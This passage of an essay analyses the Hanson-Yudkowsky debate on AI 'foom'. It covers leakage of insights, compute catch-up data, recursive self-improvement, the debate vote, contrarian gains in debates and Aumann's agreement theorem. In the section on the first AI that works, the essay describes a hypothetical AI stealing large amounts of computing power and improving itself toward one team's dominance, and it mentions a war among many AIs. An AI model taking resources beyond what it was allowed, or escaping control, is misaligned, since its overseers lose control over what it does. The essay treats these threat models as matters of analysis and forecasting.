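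Hanson said that being twice as good at one thing is often not a big advantage, because competitors can be better in many other ways. Yudkowsky himself mentioned a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worse ones took ten years to go out of business.

Leaks also shrink a team's lead. Hanson said people try to keep secrets and generally fail. A company that locates in Silicon Valley knows employees will leave and take ideas with them, but accepts this because it learns from other companies in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that a firm can keep secrets if it's willing to spend more money. When Hanson asked why firms don't do this more, Yudkowsky cited the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, as one organization that does so successfully. He also thought a secretive team could keep five insights to itself and combine them with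 ten that industry had published.

An audience member pointed out that one key idea is easier to leak than a vast database of connected knowledge. This is a problem for both Hanson and Yudkowsky. A large insight gives its discoverer a bigger lead, but a rival may be able to learn it in an afternoon. A thousand small tricks each matter little, but they are much harder to copy as a set.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Mertens and colleagues found that some companies do have lasting advantages of their own. They estimate that Microsoft used computing power about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. So Yudkowsky was right that companies can keep some know-how to themselves. But these advantages mattered mainly for smaller, cheaper models and contributed little at the frontier.

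Followers also need less and less computing power to match an existing capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, finds that the computing power required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. Using that range and the sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues, a team with a tenth of the leader's computing power could reach the leader's present level in roughly seven to fifteen months, assuming it learns of all the improvements. The leader will have advanced by then, and whether a lag of that length is dangerous depends on how much the leader can do in the meantime.

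### The first AI that works

Yudkowsky gave his main argument for a single leader, which isn't among the six that Hanson listed, in his closing remarks. He expected the key event to be the first prototype that really works. Such an AI could run controlled experiments on its own mental processes, find out which work better, and copy the results into new code. It could also buy or steal large amounts of computing power. Human researchers can't combine their brains the way an AI could add computers, and he said that hiring twice as many of them produces twice as many papers but not twice as much progress. Once an AI does most of the research on itself, Good's feedback loop begins, and Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile going critical.

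This is stronger than the arguments from IQ or the Wason task, because it doesn't require any undiscovered insights beyond those needed to build the first AI. Hanson partly answers it in his 2013 post. He grants that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor in growth. But as in 2008, he points out that growth has dozens of factors, and only the arrival of humans, farming and industry sped it up greatly, suddenly and permanently. So he thinks one more factor is unlikely to cause a foom. That's a reasonable starting point, though Yudkowsky would say that redesigning the mind that does the inventing isn't an ordinary factor.

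A commenter under the 2011 post asked why insights had to be chunky. If the world's computing power grows by 59% a year (doubling every eighteen months) and the team with the first smarter-than-human AI manages 69%, the leader's relative advantage grows by about 6.3% a year (1.69/1.59). A tenfold lead then takes about 38 years (log 10 / log 1.063). The commenter acknowledged that this was not an explosion in weeks, but expected the gap in growth rates to widen as the AI improved. If the leader instead quadrupled its computing power every year while the rest of the world stayed at 59%, a tenfold lead would take two and a half years.

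Hanson answered that the commenter had already assumed the huge asymmetry in dispute by supposing that only one team has an AI that sees things no number of human minds together could see. He also asked whether this AI was supposed to build its own computer hardware industry. The reply is a good objection to the commenter's more dramatic version, but a weaker one to the 69% example, which needs only a slightly better research assistant. However, a slight edge takes decades to matter, which gives rivals time to build their own assistants.

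Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who argues for gradual progress, objects more directly. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022), he expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before any AI that is great at it. If so, several teams will already be using AI to build AI when the process becomes powerful, and no team will reach that point alone.

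So far this has been the better description. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a gradual process in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. This process may already be speeding Anthropic up. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the independent evaluator METR found Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as it did a year earlier. A company that doubles its speed gains a year's worth of progress annually on any rival that stays at the old pace, but gains nothing on a rival that speeds up just as much.

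It's also hard to tell a feedback loop from an ordinary jump in capability. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered a sudden improvement in Anthropic's models and thought a feedback loop probably wasn't the cause. The company had been behind on a combined capability index and may have caught up, or it may have trained those models with an unusually large amount of computing power.

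The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest another possible limit on AI self-improvement. If the best algorithms help only at larger scales, an AI that improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips will gain less than past progress suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow enough in that time to inflate the results much. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

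### What the two men said later

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and much earlier than he had argued in his debate with Hanson. He took this as a reason to expect reality to be more extreme than his arguments, so it did not make him doubt foom. But much of that early progress came from people training larger networks on more data, which is closer to what Hanson described than to an AI rewriting itself.

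Yudkowsky also still expected a decisive discovery. In Alexander's summary of his view, the first AI to transform the world will come after someone finds out how to make machines truly intelligent, and won't just be GPT-3 with more parameters. Developers have since kept the Transformer and added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says teaches models to solve science problems and write code. This doesn't fit Yudkowsky's view neatly, because it is more than making GPT-3 bigger but isn't a new general design for a mind.

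Hanson had expected emulations of human brains to come first. Alexander thinks Hanson's position is probably less relevant now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. But Hanson's argument about leakage never depended on emulations, and he has kept to his conclusion. In Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), a podcast episode made in reply to an earlier one with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that a civil war among many AIs was more likely than domination by a single superintelligent one.

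## How Hanson thinks such disagreements should be argued

Hanson wrote very little in *Debating Yudkowsky* about how people should argue about a question like this one. He reported the audience vote, with "won" in quotation marks, and then discussed the question itself. We can learn more from the debate, from posts he wrote around an earlier debate in 2009, and from his academic papers on why people disagree.

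### The vote

Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion that first movers would quickly control a much larger share of their world, and 40 voted against it. Afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against. Hanson "won" only because his side lost 7 votes while Yudkowsky's lost 13, which raised Hanson's share from 47% to 51%.

The moderator called this a "highly unscientific tally" and said that many more people were now undecided. "Good," Hanson answered. "You should be undecided."

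The totals aren't enough to tell who changed their minds. They would be the same if 13 of Yudkowsky's supporters and 7 of Hanson's became undecided, if 13 people switched from Yudkowsky to Hanson while 20 of Hanson's supporters became undecided, or if 7 people switched from Hanson to Yudkowsky while 20 of Yudkowsky's supporters became undecided. Some people may also not have handed in a second ballot. A reader pointed out in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, that the 20 missing votes far outnumber the six-vote change in the margin.

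The audience also handed in its second ballots during the questions, before either man summed up. The result therefore doesn't reflect Yudkowsky's closing argument about the first AI that really works.

### Why contrarians gain votes

Hanson thought one could probably learn little about him from the result, because contrarians usually "win" such debates. He mentioned his earlier win against the economist Bryan Caplan at George Mason University in April 2009. They debated whether economists should promote liberty, meaning minimal government interference, or efficiency, meaning policies chosen by adding up what each person would pay to have them. Hanson's votes rose from 10 before the debate to 20 after it, while Caplan's fell from 42 to 25.

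Hanson still trailed, but his support had doubled, even though Caplan had given the audience some alarming counterexamples. In his opening statement, reprinted in *The Caplan-Hanson Debate* (Caplan 2024), Caplan argued that Hanson's standard would approve of the Holocaust if six trillion Nazis had each been willing to pay a dollar for it. At least ten people must have come over to Hanson, from Caplan or from not voting. The Jane Street totals don't show that anyone did, so his record of "two for two" combines two quite different results.

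Hanson's evidence about contrarians is in a 2009 post, *Why Refuse To Debate*. He had noticed that Caplan's side lost ground in a debate, and that the side of his colleague Tyler Cowen had just lost ground in another. He then looked at all 27 debates run by the organisation that had sponsored Cowen's, and found that the side with less initial support almost always gained a lot. He guessed that giving two positions equal time makes them seem more equally plausible to the audience.

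Arithmetic could also explain some of this, because the larger side has more voters to lose. In an example the economist David Henderson gave in a comment on Econlib (2020), one speaker starts with twice as many votes as the other, converts 8% of the opponent's supporters and loses 6% of his own. With 200 votes against 100, he gains 8 and loses 12, so he loses the debate even though he persuaded a larger fraction of the other side.

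Both explanations fit the Caplan debate well. They fit the Jane Street debate less well, because Hanson started with 47% of the votes and was hardly a contrarian there. But his broader hypothesis, that debates move audiences towards an even split, does fit the 32 to 33 split at Jane Street.

Hanson concluded that if most people already agree with you, you have a reason to refuse to debate, at least when your opponent can't easily publicise the refusal. He thought this was a pity, because more debates could substantially improve public opinion, and he asked his readers for ideas.

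The 2011 post also links to Hanson's pledge for economists, but this has little to do with debating. Hanson (2009) begins *Efficient economist's pledge* by thanking Caplan for being a gentlemanly partner. In the passage quoted in *The Pledge for Efficiency versus the Attack on Signaling*, Hanson promises clients that he will suggest deals that get them more of what they want and won't slant his advice to benefit himself.

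### Stating the other side's case

Hanson explained his approach to debating more directly in *On Liberty vs. Efficiency*, which he posted on the day he debated Caplan. He wrote that debaters who want to win aren't supposed to reveal their arguments in advance, but someone who wants a more productive conversation might do so. He then set out his whole argument for Caplan to read. A little earlier, in *Caplan-Hanson Debate Tuesday*, he had said he would be happy if Caplan changed his mind.

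After the 2011 debate, Hanson did something similar in writing. He stated what he took to be the key question, listed six of Yudkowsky's reasons, answered them under the same numbers, and added five reasons of his own. This makes the argument easy to check, because readers can see which point each reply is meant to answer. A LessWrong commenter noticed that in the recording, too, Hanson often summarised Yudkowsky's last argument before replying, while Yudkowsky seemed to reply without a summary. The commenter found Hanson much more effective. Another commenter pointed out that Hanson was also much louder, probably because of where the microphone was.

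This method depends on accurate summaries, and Hanson's weren't always accurate. In December 2008, his *Two Visions Of Heritage* described Yudkowsky's view as a saga in which a team of geniuses builds "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky replied that this didn't represent his views "even poorly". Hanson offered to correct any errors, and Yudkowsky published a list of his positions without the arguments for them, because he thought they had to get the positions straight first. The list said that a two-year foom would be enough. Yet Hanson described a foom taking "a few weeks" in 2011 and used "a weekend" as his example in 2013. Yudkowsky did think a very fast foom was possible, but Hanson kept describing a faster and less plausible version than the one Yudkowsky needed to defend.

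Hanson disputed only the probability of Yudkowsky's scenario. He told the Jane Street audience at the start that "there is a chance he's right", that somebody ought to be working on that chance, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. He worried that people would neglect other disruptive scenarios, such as brain emulation, because Yudkowsky's "looks so sexy". He had made the same point in 2008, when he compared Yudkowsky's scenario to global warming, which he considered a real problem that took too much attention from other future issues.

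He was less keen to do this work himself. When Yudkowsky asked in 2008 what he would advise someone with unlimited power to do, Hanson recommended thinking very carefully first. He then asked whether they could put off the question until the problem appeared, since answering it now would take a lot of effort and the problem seemed unlikely. That may be a sensible way to divide the work, but it assumes there will be time to think once the problem appears, and in a fast foom there wouldn't be.

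Arguing about a single probability also made it harder to see which part of the scenario Hanson doubted. Yudkowsky accused him of equivocating and tried to separate two questions about much greater intelligence: "Does that potential exist?" and "Is that potential centralized?"

The transcript gives this complaint some support. Shortly after saying that faster growth across the whole economy was quite likely, Hanson argued that people had used computers for decades without much effect on the growth rate, which is a reason to doubt the speed-up itself. Yudkowsky answered that those computers had been running spreadsheets, not anything like the brain's algorithm. Hanson can fairly use both kinds of argument, since evidence against either part makes foom less likely. But it matters which part someone doubts more. To use invented numbers, suppose one person gives a 50% chance to a rapid jump in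 machine intelligence and a 2% chance that one team would then take over, while another gives 10% to each. Both arrive at 1%, but the first should be preparing for enormous changes anyway.

### Why Yudkowsky was embarrassed

Early in the debate, Yudkowsky said it was "really quite embarrassing" that he and Hanson still disagreed. Both knew Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, which seems to rule out such a disagreement.

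According to the theorem, two people who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule must have equal opinions if they have common priors and their opinions are common knowledge. People have common priors if they would believe the same thing given the same information. Their opinions are common knowledge if each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains the proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away and try to estimate its age. They repeatedly exchange and revise their estimates until these stop changing. Suppose John ends at *X* years and Mary at *Y*, and consider all the possible situations in which these final estimates are common knowledge. John may have different reasons in different situations, such as a clear view or a good knowledge of cars, but his estimate is *X* in every one.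 Anyone who shared his prior, and knew only that the real situation was one of these, would therefore also estimate *X*, because the average of many *X*s is *X*. The same reasoning about Mary gives *Y*. Since John and Mary share a prior, and the same prior and information can give only one estimate, *X* = *Y*.

John and Mary don't need to exchange any evidence, because each person's opinion is itself evidence. In a 2008 post, *The Mechanics of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky illustrated this with two people who have separate evidence about how a fair coin landed. You announce an 80% chance of heads, which means your evidence favours heads by 4 to 1. The other person takes this fully into account and answers 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Their own evidence must favour tails by 12 to 1, since 4/1 × 1/12 = 1/3, so you should also move to 25% rather than meet in the middle. Yudkowsky insisted that changing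 your belief isn't a concession to the other person, as changing your offer would be in a business deal.

People can still disagree when they don't fully trust each other's reasoning. Suppose the other person thinks you are overconfident and treats your 4 to 1 odds for heads as only 2 to 1. If they still answer 25%, their own evidence must be 6 to 1 for tails. If you think they were wrong to discount your odds, you combine 4/1 with 1/6 and get 4 to 6, or 40%. (Yudkowsky's post has 57%, which doesn't follow from these odds.) Your 40% differs from their 25% only because you disagree about how much weight your judgement deserves.

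Hanson's papers make this kind of disagreement harder to excuse. He and Cowen point out that the result still holds when many of its assumptions are relaxed, so people can be unsure of each other's opinions and reason imperfectly. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that two agents with a common prior can come close to agreement in a conversation of reasonable length. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, showed that people with common priors can't publicly predict the direction in which someone will disagree with them. If John says the car is six years old and Mary then says three, she shouldn't be able to predict that his next answer will be above three. Real people make such predictions easily, and after three years of argument, Hanson and Yudkowsky could surely have made them about each other.

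That leaves the priors. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most people start out assuming that they reason better than others do. They cite a survey in which 94% of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Because people criticise this assumption in others, Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest, though they think people usually deceive themselves about this. They thank Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on the paper.

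Philosophers have questioned whether the theorem's conditions are reasonable. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* argues that the usual case for common priors shows only that rational people update on the same prior, not that they know what it is. This weakens the theorem as a standard for real arguments. Even if we accept the standard, it implies only that somebody has made a mistake, not who made it.

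Yudkowsky listed three reasons people give for continuing to disagree: the other side's arguments are clearly flawed, the other side clearly hasn't taken your arguments into account, or the other side clearly trusts itself too much. He added that creationists use all three against scientists. Hanson commented that you must also assume your opponent doesn't know you would disagree only when one of these things was clearly true. If they knew that, your continued disagreement would be a reason for them to back down. Each man could have used this reasoning against the other, and neither backed down.

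Yudkowsky thought that arguments about who is more biased end in "psychoanalysis and noise", and that two careful people would mostly trade arguments about the subject itself. This is good practical advice, and it's largely what they did. But *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (Hanson 2003) suggests why it may not have been enough. The paper concerns people who want to be perfect Bayesians but can't do all the computations. If their estimates pass some simple consistency checks, they can disagree about a fact only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about someone's average error across all possible situations. No fact about the actual world is relevant to that average. Exchanging more facts therefore won't remove the disagreement, which is fundamentally about how well each person reasons.

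### Old concepts and new ones

Hanson and Yudkowsky had much the same facts about chimpanzees, farming and Eurisko, but they disagreed about which concepts to apply to them. They were still arguing about this in 2013.

Yudkowsky had complained in June 2012 about what he called "reference class tennis". A reference class is a group of past cases that someone uses to predict a new one. He said the supply of such classes was unlimited, and that people picked a favourite and refused to leave it. He thought Hanson's "one true analogy" was to the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky preferred his conversations with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the two of them imagined someone doing a particular thing and tried to work out what would happen.

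Hanson replied in *Foom Debate, Again* (February 2013) that this didn't describe his position well. He didn't believe that one analogy was true and all the others false, or that a hidden law required the next transition to resemble the earlier ones. He was again recommending vetted abstractions, meaning concepts already tested on real cases. He thought growth economics was the best source of these for thinking about a large, sudden rise in the world's overall abilities. In his view, a forecaster should first learn what has sped up or slowed down growth, and in what conditions, and then ask how AI compares. He accepted that a new problem may need some new concepts, but not that this was a reason to ignore most of the old ones.

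Hanson had also been willing to argue about mechanisms. In *What Core Argument?*, from December 2008, he appealed to outside opinion, saying that foom was far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would estimate, but he also criticised Yudkowsky's reasoning directly. Yudkowsky had argued that evolution built the brain haphazardly, that neurons are very slow, and that most possible minds are far more extreme than ours. Hanson agreed that better designs probably existed, but said this doesn't show how easily anyone could find a lot of them quickly. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could go beyond human ability just by correcting our visible flaws. He thought cutting out the time scientists spend on red herrings and silly ideas would alone speed up their thinking at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how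 to make a car.

That was a good reply, and it needed no economics. It is also the kind of argument Yudkowsky said he wanted, so his charge of reference class tennis is somewhat unfair.

Yudkowsky's underlying worry still seems right. Growth economists have many cases to study, but in all of them human minds did the inventing. If an AI takes over that work, the old concepts may leave out what has changed. Hanson's own history supports the worry, since someone who had carefully studied farming economies would have had well-tested concepts but probably still would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution.

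New concepts have the opposite problem. Yudkowsky relied on "optimization power", a process's ability to produce results that would almost never happen by chance. His main examples of a basic change in optimization power were the origin of natural selection and the arrival of human minds. It's easy to find a concept that fits two past events, and nobody had used this one to make forecasts that others could check. Hanson himself has only three great transitions to draw on, but his concepts have also had to explain a lot of ordinary growth.

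Hanson's rule about using vetted abstractions doesn't settle which field to take them from. Evolutionary biology is also well tested, and Yudkowsky used it to argue that a small change in design separates us from chimpanzees. Hanson preferred economics because he thought of intelligence as something like "betterness", covering a vast range of things we care about, and economists study such broad improvements. Yudkowsky said in the debate that he was imagining a lead in a "relatively narrow, single technology". Anyone who agrees with him about that will think growth economics is the wrong field to use. By choosing economics, Hanson therefore assumed part of what they were arguing about.

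Hanson's and Yudkowsky's forecasting records don't yet show which method is better. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of whose predictions had done better, one commenter thought it reasonable to postpone judgement on most of the questions. Another thought computing power had turned out to be more important than Yudkowsky's models predicted.

Hanson set a limit on his rule, writing that old concepts should mostly shape our view of AI "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth". He also wrote that a mature study of AI could later change how we think about other kinds of growth. Companies now measure the share of AI development work that AI systems do. If that share continues to rise, growth economists will, by Hanson's standard, have to test their concepts against it.
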